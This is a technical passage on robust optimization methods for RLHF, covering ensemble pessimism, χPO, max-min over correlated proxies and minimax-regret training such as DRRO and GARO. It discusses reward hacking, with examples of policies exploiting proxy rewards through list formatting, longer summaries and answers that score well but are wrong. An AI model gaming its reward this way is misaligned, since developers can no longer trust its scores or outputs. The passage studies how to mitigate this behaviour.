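$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

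As with the KL weights on data, the adversary's best choice is an exponential tilt, here toward low rewards: $Q(r)\propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$. The resulting effective reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Training then uses $\tilde r$ as an ordinary reward. Like the log-mean-exp of the losses, it approaches the mean when $\beta$ is high and the worst value, here the ensemble's lowest score, when $\beta$ is low. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the expectation is $e^{-\mu/\beta+s^2/2\beta^2}$, so

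$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance-penalized rule, with the size of the penalty now determined by $\beta$. The effect can be large:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | Effective reward, β = 1 | Effective reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.875 | −0.25 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.595 | 0.55 |

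The order reverses at $\beta=0.3$. At $\beta=0.1$, training on the mean would multiply the odds of A over B by about 55, while training on the effective reward multiplies the odds of B over A by nearly 3,000.

Fixing the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$, like fixing KLDPO's temperature, lets the radius vary. At $\beta=0.1$, the adversary's KL divergence is $s^2/2\beta^2$, which is 12.5 for response A and 0.5 for response B. A KL ball with a fixed radius $\rho$ would instead subtract $s\sqrt{2\rho}$ from the mean reward. At $\rho=0.5$, this subtracts one standard deviation, and the two responses tie.

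In the formula, $\beta$ also limits both the policy's movement and the adversary. Hahami and colleagues use one value for simplicity and note that developers could use separate ones. Uncertainty by itself does not require caution. Their Bayesian version of the derivation averages over the uncertain reward without an adversary and gives $\mu+s^2/2\beta$, which would raise response A to 2.25.

In practice, $p$ comes from a small ensemble. With five members, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of 71%. The normal approximation can also be too low. If eight of ten members score a response at 1 and two score it at 0, the exact formula at $\beta=0.1$ gives 0.16, but the approximation gives −0.09, below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles because the finer shape of the distribution is even harder to estimate. For an ensemble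 of $k$ members, the exact formula never exceeds the lowest score by more than $\beta\ln k$. This margin is 0.16 with five members and $\beta=0.1$, so unless rewards are on a very small scale, the exact formula behaves much like the lowest-score rule that did poorly in the 2023 experiments. The paper has no training runs to show whether the approximation does better.

### Pessimistic DPO

The comparisons themselves can indicate which rewards are uncertain. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives each response an interval of possible rewards, $\hat r\pm\kappa$, where $\hat r$ is the fitted reward. The adversary always picks the lower end, so the robust policy is the ordinary DPO policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$ and rescaled. In principle, a developer can apply this correction to a finished DPO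 model without retraining it.

The radius $\kappa$ comes from a graph that links two responses whenever the dataset compares them, with the number of comparisons as the link's strength. A response with weak links to the rest gets a wide interval. For example, if the data compare A with B 100 times and B with C once, C's radius is about twice that of A or B. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, if the graph is connected, the intervals contain the true rewards with high probability.

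Preference data for language models seldom form such a graph. Most prompts have just two responses, which then have equal radii, so the penalties cancel and the odds between them stay the same. Responses that nobody compared are not in the graph. The language-model test instead used an ambiguity score based on the policy's own margins. Accuracy on Anthropic's HH data was 58% before and after the correction, with a confidence interval that included 50%. The average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses rose from 22.0 to 23.1, although a pessimistic policy would normally be less confident. The method did better in a small gridworld whose dataset covered some actions much more thoroughly than others, where it earned 7% more reward than DPO and violated safety constraints 73% less often.

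### Chi-squared regularization

A set of rewards can also become a penalty on the policy. Suppose that the true reward is $\hat r+\delta$, and that the root-mean-square error $\delta$ over the reference policy's responses is at most $\epsilon$. Constants do not affect the choice of policy, so let $\delta$ average zero there. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which earlier gave the worst-case weights for a chi-squared ball of data, now gives

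$$\mathbb E_\pi[\delta]=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big)\delta\Big]\;\ge\;-\epsilon\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The worst-case reward is therefore the proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with the policy's chi-squared distance from the reference. As with shifts in the data, chi-squared increases much more than KL when something rare becomes common.

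*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of pessimism into DPO. Its method, χPO, combines a chi-squared penalty with the usual KL penalty. DPO's implied reward is $\beta\ln z$, up to a constant, where $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. χPO replaces it with $\beta(z+\ln z)$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and a response should have a reward 0.5 higher than one whose probability has not changed. To represent that gap, DPO multiplies the better response's probability by 148, whereas χPO multiplies it by about 4.5.

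In theory, χPO needs enough data to cover the policy it has to match. For simple linear policies, DPO's guarantee needs enough data to cover every policy that training might produce, including ones that favor responses hardly present in the dataset. Huang and colleagues prove χPO's guarantee under the Bradley-Terry model and show that no method can achieve a guarantee of this kind for general preferences. χPO's guarantee also assumes that the data come from the reference policy. If another model wrote the responses, closeness to the reference no longer indicates where the data support the reward model.

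### Rewards correlated with the proxy

A bound on the error is hard to justify when nobody knows how the proxy fails. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the true reward has a correlation of $c$ with the proxy on the reference policy's behavior. They normalize both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 there. Any reward in the set then has the form

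$$r=c\,\hat r+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;u,$$

where $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses $u$. If $P$ is the policy's average proxy reward, the worst-case reward is

$$cP-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-P^2}.$$

The chi-squared divergence measures how far the policy has moved in total, and $P^2$ is the part of that movement that follows the proxy. The adversary can exploit only the rest. With $c=0.9$, a policy with $P=2$ and a divergence of 5 has a worst-case reward of 1.36. Raising $P$ to 3 with a divergence of 34 lowers the worst case to 0.52. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward for behavior that the reference policy never shows, so the adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low.

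ORPO, an earlier method by Laidlaw and co-authors, penalizes the whole divergence, including the part that follows the proxy. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated control tasks and one RLHF task, in which a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model stood in for the true reward. The reference policy scores zero on every measure in this table:

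| | ORPO, true reward | Max-min, true reward | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policies have much less severe worst cases in the first two tasks, although ORPO earned more true reward in three of the five. But every worst case is negative, and the reference policy would have scored zero. An exact solution to the max-min problem could never score below zero in the worst case, so training did not find one and did not guarantee any improvement over the reference policy. Part of the difficulty is estimating the divergence, which requires a second network, the discriminator, to compare the trained policy's behavior with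 the reference policy's. Training ORPO's discriminator for longer improved ORPO's worst case in all four control tasks, and in tomato watering ORPO then beat the max-min method.

On the original scale of the RLHF task, the reference policy scored 15.97, an ensemble baseline 16.12, the max-min policy 16.32 and ORPO 16.51. The max-min policy's gain over the reference was more than double the ensemble's but only about two-thirds of ORPO's.

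A linear version restricts the adversary further. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights, and the adversary chooses only the weights. Against this smaller set, the linear policies' worst cases were positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. The developer can also see from the weights where a policy is vulnerable. In traffic, the reward function that was worst for the original max-min policy had nearly all its weight on the distance between vehicles. When the researchers evaluated the linear policies on features of the true reward that the proxy had left out, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. They did not try the linear version in RLHF, where each reward was a single score with no separate features to reweight.

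### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble of reward models represents doubt only where its members disagree. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data had a list format. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, roughly half of the policy's responses did. In summarization, an ensemble trained on summary quality doubled the length of the summaries, while one trained on factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. The individual members pushed the policy in the same directions.

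A variance penalty can amplify an error that all ensemble members share. Suppose every member overrates a list by 0.5, giving it a mean reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while a better plain answer has a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. At $\beta=0.1$, their effective rewards are 0.99 and 0.60. The list's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.39 because the members' scores for it vary less.

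Adding members does not solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the standard formula for the variance of an average of $J$ errors, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ with the others:

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big).$$

At a correlation of 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and adding more can never reduce it further than two independent ones would. Similarly, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the one that is optimal for the members' average reward, including any bias they share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a policy's solutions to school math problems. Late in training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while the share of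 correct answers fell.

The scores alone cannot reveal an error that every member of the ensemble shares. Adding any amount $h(x,y)$ to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting such errors requires outside evidence or further assumptions. A confidence region has the same limitation, because it accounts for having too few comparisons but assumes that the features the network learned in pretraining are adequate. If they are not, more data can shrink the region around the wrong reward and leave the true one outside.

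A correlation set can include errors that every member shares, but a high correlation is only weak evidence that the proxy is safe to optimize. If 8% of the reference policy's responses contain lists, lists are no better or worse than other responses, and the proxy adds an unearned 0.5 to each list, the proxy's correlation with a true reward of variance 1 is still 0.99. The policy can then use lists in every response and gain the extra 0.5 each time.

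Afrin and Shihab propose measuring shared error by scoring the same responses with two outside measures of quality, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. If only one measure is used, its random errors can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble. With two, those errors cancel on average, but only if they are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. The errors of a second language model trained on similar data may not be independent.

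## Worst-case regret in place of worst-case value

Minimizing worst-case loss can keep training focused on a case where no policy could do better, like the even mixture of objectives in the MAESTRO example. Minimizing worst-case regret avoids this by scoring the policy's shortfall from the best policy under the same reward function:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\max_{\pi'}\mathbb E_{\pi'}[r]-\mathbb E_\pi[r]\Big\}.$$

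The set $\mathcal R$ can be the same as before, but the adversary now picks the reward function under which another policy would outperform the chosen one by the most. As Kurtz and van Parys (2026) recount in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Leonard Savage proposed the regret criterion in 1951 because Abraham Wald's 1945 worst-case criterion seemed too cautious.

### What the comparison changes

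Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, applied regret to uncertain data distributions. In their smallest example, a model must predict numbers from one of two sources without knowing which. One source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model can predict only 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error:

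| Prediction | Loss, steady source | Loss, noisy source | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.03** |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6, which lowers the loss on the noisy source by 0.03 but raises it on the steady one by 0.21. At least 0.25 of the noisy source's loss is unavoidable. Regret subtracts the best achievable loss from each source's loss, as the excess-loss correction does for groups with noisy labels.

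But minimax regret can also mislead, because its choice can depend on models that nobody would use. Agarwal and Zhang give a second example, with three models and two distributions. Model 1 has losses of 0 and 1, model 2 has 0.50 and 0.90, and model 3 has 0.51 and 0.40. Model 3 is the sensible choice, and DRO picks it. Minimax regret picks model 2, because model 1's loss of 0 on the first distribution gives models 2 and 3 worst-case regrets of 0.50 and 0.51. If we delete model 1, which neither criterion would choose, minimax regret switches to model 3.

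Regret has a clearer advantage when no policy can do well in some situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns nearly full reward on average, so ordinary training may settle on that habit. An adversary that maximizes regret picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere, because another policy would do much better there, whereas one that minimizes reward may pick mazes in which every policy does badly. In the experiments, regret-based training produced the corner habit less often than ordinary training but did not always prevent it. The method needs a reliable reward signal in the situations the adversary picks, and RLHF has only a proxy for the true reward.

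*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses regret to choose training problems for GRPO. For one model trained on reasoning problems, accuracy on the worst source of problems was 18.9% with uniform sampling and 21.8% with the paper's sampler. Exp3, a standard algorithm for this kind of choice, reached 21.7%, so in that case adapting the mixture mattered more than which adaptive sampler was used.

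The designer must also decide how much information the benchmark policy can use. Ex-ante regret compares the policy with the best single policy for the whole population. Ex-post regret, which *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) uses, compares it with the best decision in each case. Suppose half of users want response A, half want response B, and each user gives a reward of 1 for the one they want and 0 for the other. Every mixture of A and B then has an ex-ante regret of 0 and an ex-post regret of 0.5. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) applies the ex-ante form to the stock-ordering problem that Scarf studied. DRO gets the best worst-case profit by design, but its advantage there is much smaller than the regret method's advantage in regret.

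### An adversary that raises rewards

Wang and colleagues applied ex-ante regret to RLHF in distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO). Their uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball of distributions over users' reward functions, centered on the proxy. A policy's expected reward depends only on the users' mean reward, so for each prompt the adversary can in effect choose any list of mean rewards within distance $\delta$ of the proxy's list. This is because the mean moves no further than the Wasserstein distance between the distributions, and shifting every reward function by the same amount makes the two distances equal. Since only the mean matters, disagreement among users has no effect. A population split evenly between A and B is equivalent to one in which everyone is indifferent, so this set does not protect minorities.

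Take one prompt with possible responses $1,\dots,n$ and proxy rewards $\hat r_i$. The adversary adds an error to each reward, and the sizes of the errors may sum to at most $\delta$. Against a given rival policy, it does best to put the whole error on the response whose probability differs most between the two policies. The resulting gap is convex in the rival's probabilities, so the worst rival always gives a single response $i$. That rival differs most from $\pi$ on response $i$ itself, by $1-\pi_i$, and the worst-case regret is

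$$\max_i\big\{\hat r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\big\}-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j.$$

The adversary therefore raises the reward of the response with the largest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, which has a high proxy reward but too little probability. An adversary that minimizes value instead lowers the reward of the policy's most probable response, so the policy maximizes $\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j-\delta\max_i\pi_i$. The penalty does not depend on which response the proxy ranks first, so the policy can reduce it only by spreading probability more evenly.

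Minimizing regret is NP-hard for many problems, including some linear ones. It is easy here because there are only $n$ rivals to check and, in theory, the policy's probabilities can be set separately for each prompt.

This contrast depends on how the set measures error. If every reward may be wrong by up to $\delta$, the value adversary lowers all of them by $\delta$, which leaves the policy's choice unchanged. The regret adversary, by Wang and colleagues' formula, has the same effect as before but with twice the radius, so regret is the more cautious criterion under this set.

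### Three responses to one prompt

The regret-robust policy follows what Wang and colleagues call a water-filling rule. With the responses numbered from highest proxy reward to lowest, the rule sets a threshold $t$ that no $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ may exceed. Each response with a proxy reward above $t$ then needs a probability of at least $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$, and response 1 gets whatever is left. Lowering $t$ weakens the adversary but moves probability to worse responses. This is worthwhile until the total shortfall from response 1 among the responses above the threshold, $\sum_i(\hat r_1-\hat r_i)$, reaches $\delta$, or until the minimum probabilities sum to 1.

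Suppose the proxy rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the radius is 0.5. The threshold falls to 0.65, where responses 1 and 2 need probabilities of $0.35/0.5=0.7$ and $0.15/0.5=0.3$. The value-robust policy splits its answers equally between them. The table compares the two policies at this radius and at a larger one:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average proxy reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
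|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.5, value-robust | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | **0.65** | 0.35 |
| Radius 0.5, regret-robust | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | **0.21** |
| Radius 2, value-robust | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | **−0.07** | 1.73 |
| Radius 2, regret-robust | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.88 | −0.19 | **1.05** |

Both policies start using response 2 at a radius of 0.2 and response 3, the worst one, at a radius of 1.8. At 1.8, the value-robust policy jumps straight to giving response 3 a third of the time, while the regret-robust policy adds it gradually and approaches a third only at very large radii.

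The regret-robust policy may not hedge at all when there are many good responses. Suppose that one response has a proxy reward of 1 and 1,000 others have 0.9. The others' total shortfall is 100, so the regret-robust policy always gives the top response at any radius below 100. The value-robust policy spreads its answers over all 1,001 once the radius passes 0.1, which lowers its proxy reward by only about 0.1. If the top response leads only because its proxy reward is too high, the regret-robust policy has no protection. Wang and colleagues note, however, that the radius has to grow with the number of responses.

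### When the proxy ranks responses correctly

Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward always rises with the proxy reward, the regret-robust policy earns at least as much true reward as the value-robust policy at the same radius. This is because, for every $k$, it gives at least as much total probability to the $k$ highest-ranked responses. For example, if the true reward of response 2 were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the regret-robust policy at radius 0.5 would earn 0.73 and the value-robust policy would earn 0.55.

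But under the same condition, a non-robust policy does at least as well as either robust policy, because it always gives the response that the proxy correctly ranks first. The theorem shows that regret robustness reduces performance less than value robustness does when neither is necessary.

If the proxy ranks responses incorrectly, the value-robust policy can instead earn more than the regret-robust one. If the true rewards of responses 1 and 2 are swapped, the value-robust policy earns 0.90 at radius 0.5 and the regret-robust policy earns 0.86. If response 3 has a true reward of 2, the value-robust policy earns 1.27 at radius 2 and the regret-robust policy earns 0.95.

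Wang and colleagues also compare the two policies theoretically by how well the reward model's training data cover them. Their bound on the value-robust policy's regret depends only on coverage of the truly best policy. Their bound for the regret-robust policy depends on the difference between the best policy and every other policy that could be best under some reward in the set. They note that the exposure shared by two similar policies can cancel, which makes the second bound tighter.

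The second bound can also be much looser. Suppose response A makes up 90% of the data and has a proxy reward of 1, while response B makes up 10% and has a proxy reward of 0.9. If the average error, weighted by the data, is at most 0.02, B's true reward could be 0.2 higher than its proxy reward, so B might be the better response. If A is truly best, the value-robust bound is 0.04 and the regret-robust bound is 0.4. These are only upper bounds on regret, but they show the advantage of value-based pessimism when the proxy's errors are largest on rare responses.

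### Turning regret into a training bonus

A language model's possible responses are too numerous to list, so Wang and colleagues work from the gradient of the objective. The gradient equals the ordinary one with a bonus of $\delta$ added to the reward of the adversary's chosen response. Their "hard" version of GRPO adds this bonus to one of the 16 responses sampled for each prompt. The "soft" version spreads it, as follows:

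1. Score the sampled responses with the proxy.
2. Compute each response's share $p_k$ of the group's total probability under the current policy.
3. Add a bonus $b_k$ to each proxy reward.
4. Normalize the new rewards within the group and update the policy as in ordinary GRPO.

With $G$ responses per group and a temperature $\tau$, their formula for the soft bonus simplifies to

$$b_k=\delta\,G\;\frac{e^{(\hat r_k-\delta p_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j \frac{1}{p_j}\,e^{(\hat r_j-\delta p_j)/\tau}}.$$

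Within a group, the regret bonus is largest for responses with high proxy rewards and low probabilities. The KL adversary of Hahami and colleagues instead penalizes disagreement among reward models. The regret bonus needs no ensemble and adds almost no computation, but it uses no evidence about which rewards are unreliable.

The two versions give bonuses of very different sizes. At the default radius of 40, the hard bonus is much larger than typical differences in proxy reward, so after normalization each update mostly reinforces a single response. The soft bonus is 2.5 for every response if all 16 have equal rewards and probabilities. But two responses of 100 tokens can easily differ in probability by a factor of a million. If the least probable response has a one-in-a-million share of the group's probability, and no proxy reward exceeds that response's by more than 2, every bonus is smaller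 than 0.002 and the soft method is almost identical to GRPO. Wang and colleagues do not report the size of the bonuses during training, so it is unclear how much the bonuses contributed to the results.

### The experiment and its judge

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset. A 184-million-parameter reward model supplied the proxy, and a larger reward model acted as the judge. The table shows each method's highest judge score during training, as a gain over the starting policy and averaged over five seeds:

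| | Peak judge score | Proxy score at that point | KL from starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus and growing radius | **1.43** | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRRO, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Value-robust DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The best version of DRRO beat GRPO by 0.16, but the hard version scored below both GRPO and PPO, so the regret criterion alone does not explain the gain. The best version also needed the soft bonus and a radius that grew as the policy moved away from its starting point.

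Value-robust DRO's low score is weak evidence against the value criterion. Wang and colleagues gave both robust methods the same information about the radius, but a radius that suits one objective can be much too large for the other, as the three-response example shows. At a radius of zero, the value-robust method is plain GRPO, which scored 1.27, so a search that included small radii should have found a version at least about that good. The paper describes no search for the value-robust method, but it does describe one over 20 combinations of settings for the soft version with a growing radius. The best combination had the highest growth rate that the search allowed.

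The judge was not fully independent either. It never supplied rewards during policy training, but it labeled the 20,000 comparisons the researchers used to fine-tune the proxy. Their procedure also uses it to set the initial radius and tune the other settings. A gain could therefore partly reflect a better fit to this judge, and no people rated the responses.

The other baselines also make the result harder to interpret. Both ensembles scored below plain PPO, as did two other published methods for limiting over-optimization, at 0.96 and 0.87. Either these methods reduce performance in this setting or the researchers did not tune them well. Every run omitted the usual KL penalty, so the experiment does not show whether DRRO works better than a well-chosen penalty.

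The proxy in the main experiment agreed with the judge on 85.7% of response pairs. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a proxy that agreed on 73.6% and another that agreed on 95.2%. With the best proxy, all the methods performed similarly. Wang and colleagues report the clearest gain from DRRO with the 85.7% proxy, which was useful but still made mistakes.

### Regret when the size of the error is unknown

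DRRO still needs a radius, and a learned reward model does not come with one. Kurtz and van Parys call predictions like the reward model's "wild" because they are usually accurate but have no useful bound on their errors. They also show that minimizing regret can give less protection than trusting the prediction completely.

In one example, a company chooses where to put a hub for customers whose locations it can only predict. It wants to minimize the average squared distance to the customers, so the best location is their average position. The regret of any other location is its squared distance from that average, and the regret-optimal hub sits at the center of all the averages in the uncertainty set. If customers could be anywhere, this center is the predicted average whatever the radius, so the robust objective doesn't change the hub's location. In an example with a limited set of customer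 locations, the regret-optimal hub did worse than the uncorrected one, both when the prediction was right and in the worst case at every radius.

Their alternative, globalized adversarial regret optimization (GARO), measures what a decision loses because the developer did not know the right radius. For a policy, the adversarial regret at radius $\gamma$ is

$$A(\pi,\gamma)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{r\in\mathcal R_\gamma}\mathbb E_{\pi'}[r]-\min_{r\in\mathcal R_\gamma}\mathbb E_\pi[r],$$

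where $\mathcal R_\gamma$ is the uncertainty set with that radius. The rival is now the policy with the best worst-case reward, and each policy faces its own adversary. GARO looks for the smallest $\alpha$ such that some policy satisfies $A(\pi,\gamma)\le\alpha\,\varphi(\gamma)$ at every radius in a chosen range. The developer picks the function $\varphi$, which sets how much more loss is acceptable at larger radii.

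In the opening example of the company with two user groups, suppose the limit on group B's share could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The largest amount by which a policy's worst-case utility falls short of the best available at the same limit is 0.41 for policy 1, 0.08 for policy 2 and 0.14 for policy 3. With a constant $\varphi$, GARO picks policy 2, and the company does not have to commit to one limit.

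Kurtz and van Parys tested GARO on simulated purchasing problems with 50 items and uncertain costs. With normally distributed costs, most versions of GARO gave a better combination of average and worst-case cost than the other methods. Ordinary regret returned the uncorrected solution at small radii and did very badly at larger ones, although they could compute only an approximate version of it. Standard robust optimization worked best at radii so small that the uncertainty set contained none of the training data, and its formal guarantee therefore covered none of the test cases. When costs had occasional extreme values, the GARO versions that allowed more loss at large radii had higher worst-case costs than most of the alternatives.

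Applying GARO to language models would take a lot of compute. Computing the adversarial regret requires the best attainable worst-case reward at each radius, and finding that would mean a separate robust training run for each radius. A developer who has already trained policies at several radii could approximate GARO with less compute by evaluating each policy at all of those radii and keeping the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

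## Setting the size of the uncertainty set

Most robust methods, unlike GARO, require the developer to choose one radius. The radius can allow for sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows and can be covered by a small ball around the data. It can also allow for the possibility that future users may differ from the people who supplied the data, a difference that collecting more comparisons from the same people does not reduce. A radius that suits one purpose can be thousands of times too large or too small for the other.

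### Allowing for sampling error

Suppose a developer sorts $n$ comparisons into $K$ topics and wants a ball that contains the topics' true shares with about 95% probability. The developer can set the radius using Pearson's chi-squared test. The chi-squared distance between the true and observed shares, multiplied by $n$, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, so the radius is that distribution's 95th percentile divided by $n$. With 15 topics and 10,000 comparisons, the percentile is 23.7 and the radius is 0.0024. *DRO-REBEL* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) uses this rule in a simulation with groups.

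The rule works for topics but not for individual comparisons, most of which appear in a dataset only once. KL and chi-squared balls exclude any distribution that includes unseen comparisons. The true population nearly always includes some, so no finite radius is large enough to cover it.

A Wasserstein ball can reach unseen comparisons, but the radius it needs may shrink very slowly. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) gives the bound

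$$\Pr(W_1>\rho)\le e^{-n\rho^2/2B^2}$$

with a constant $B$, which leads to a 95% radius of $2.45B/\sqrt n$. That rate cannot hold for data that vary continuously in three or more dimensions, because $n$ points leave gaps that close more slowly. The general rate in $m$ dimensions is about $n^{-1/m}$. With 30 dimensions, halving the radius takes $2^{30}$ times as much data, or about a billion times. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, work out the consequence for controllers that face $d$-dimensional noise. The extra cost of the robust controller grows at most linearly with a small radius, so keeping that cost within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the optimum takes a number of samples that grows like $1/\epsilon^d$.

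*Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) argues that such radii are too pessimistic because they ignore the loss function. A model may depend on only a few features of the data, in which case errors in the other features do no harm.

Profile inference, which Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) introduced, uses the loss to set a smaller radius. It has three steps:

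1. For the true best parameters $\theta^*$, find the smallest change to the data that would make $\theta^*$ optimal.
2. Work out how the size of that change varies from one random sample to another.
3. Use its 95th percentile as the radius.

The developer does not know $\theta^*$ and so has to approximate the percentile. A simple example is estimating a mean from $n$ vectors with squared error as the loss. The optimal value for a dataset is its average, so the smallest change to the data that makes the true mean optimal is to shift every vector by the sample average's error. The radius is then the typical length of that error, which halves when the amount of data quadruples, whatever the number of dimensions.

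Both approaches compare a sample with the population that produced it, so both radii approach zero as the dataset grows, even if the product's users have nothing in common with the labelers.

### Converting a group's share into a radius

To prepare for a change of population, the developer can start from the smallest group that the model should protect. Suppose the group supplies a fraction $a$ of the comparisons and no other group supplies the same ones. To turn the dataset into that group's data, the adversary multiplies its weights by $1/a$ and sets all the others to zero. The distances are

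$$\chi^2=a\Big(\frac1a-1\Big)^2+(1-a)=\frac1a-1,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\ln\frac1a,\qquad \mathrm{TV}=1-a.$$

A developer who expects the group only to grow can use a much smaller ball:

| Change in the group's share | Chi-squared | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20% to 100% | 4 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 5% to 20% | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
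| 5% to 100% | 19 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The full conversion for a 5% group requires a chi-squared radius about 8,000 times the sampling radius of 0.0024 above.

These radii are larger than necessary when groups label the same pairs. In the earlier example, 90% of group A and 20% of group B preferred response 1, and B supplied 20% of the comparisons, so the pooled rate was 76%. Lowering the pooled rate to B's rate of 20% takes a chi-squared radius of 1.72, a KL radius of 0.70 or a total variation radius of 0.56, because many of A's comparisons agree with B's.

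A ball large enough for the intended group also contains many other shifts. The next table shows the largest share of the total weight that the adversary can give to ten comparisons out of 10,000:

| Uncertainty set | Sized for a 20% group | Sized for a 5% group |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chi-squared | 6% | 14% |
| KL | 32% | 53% |
| Total variation | 80% | 95% |

If those ten labels are wrong, they can determine more than half of the objective under a KL ball sized for a 5% group. CVaR caps each weight at $1/a$ times its usual value, which is exactly enough to put all the weight on a group with share $a$. Each of the three balls contains every set of weights that respects this cap. For chi-squared, the average of $nq_i$ is 1 and each $nq_i$ is at most $1/a$, so the average of $(nq_i)^2$ is at most $1/a$ and the distance is at most $1/a-1$. CVaR therefore gives the same protection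 while allowing less concentration on a few comparisons.

The difference matters most when a few losses are extreme. If losses follow a normal distribution, the worst case for a 5% group is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean with CVaR and 2.45 with KL.

### Convergence rates

Larger sets may also require more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the parameter error shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for both WDPO and KLDPO, slower than DPO's $n^{-1/2}$. The slower rate comes from their method of proof. They first show that the robust loss on the sample is within about $n^{-1/2}$ of its true value. Near the optimum, the loss rises with the square of the parameter error, so an uncertainty of $n^{-1/2}$ in the loss permits a parameter error of $n^{-1/4}$. The proof for DPO instead works directly with the gradient.

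KLDPO's bound also contains the factor $e^{L/\lambda}$, where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $\lambda$ is the lowest temperature that the theory allows. With a maximum loss of 2 and a temperature of 0.1, the highest Xu and colleagues used for Llama, this factor multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 485 million. We can therefore learn little about their trained models from the bound.

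General DRO theory gives a better rate. Blanchet and colleagues describe a theorem for divergence balls with a fixed radius. Under regularity conditions, the robust estimate approaches the robust solution for unlimited data at the rate $n^{-1/2}$. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) contains a similar result for robust objectives with a fixed level of robustness. Whether a better analysis can close KLDPO's gap therefore depends mainly on whether its loss and policy satisfy these conditions.

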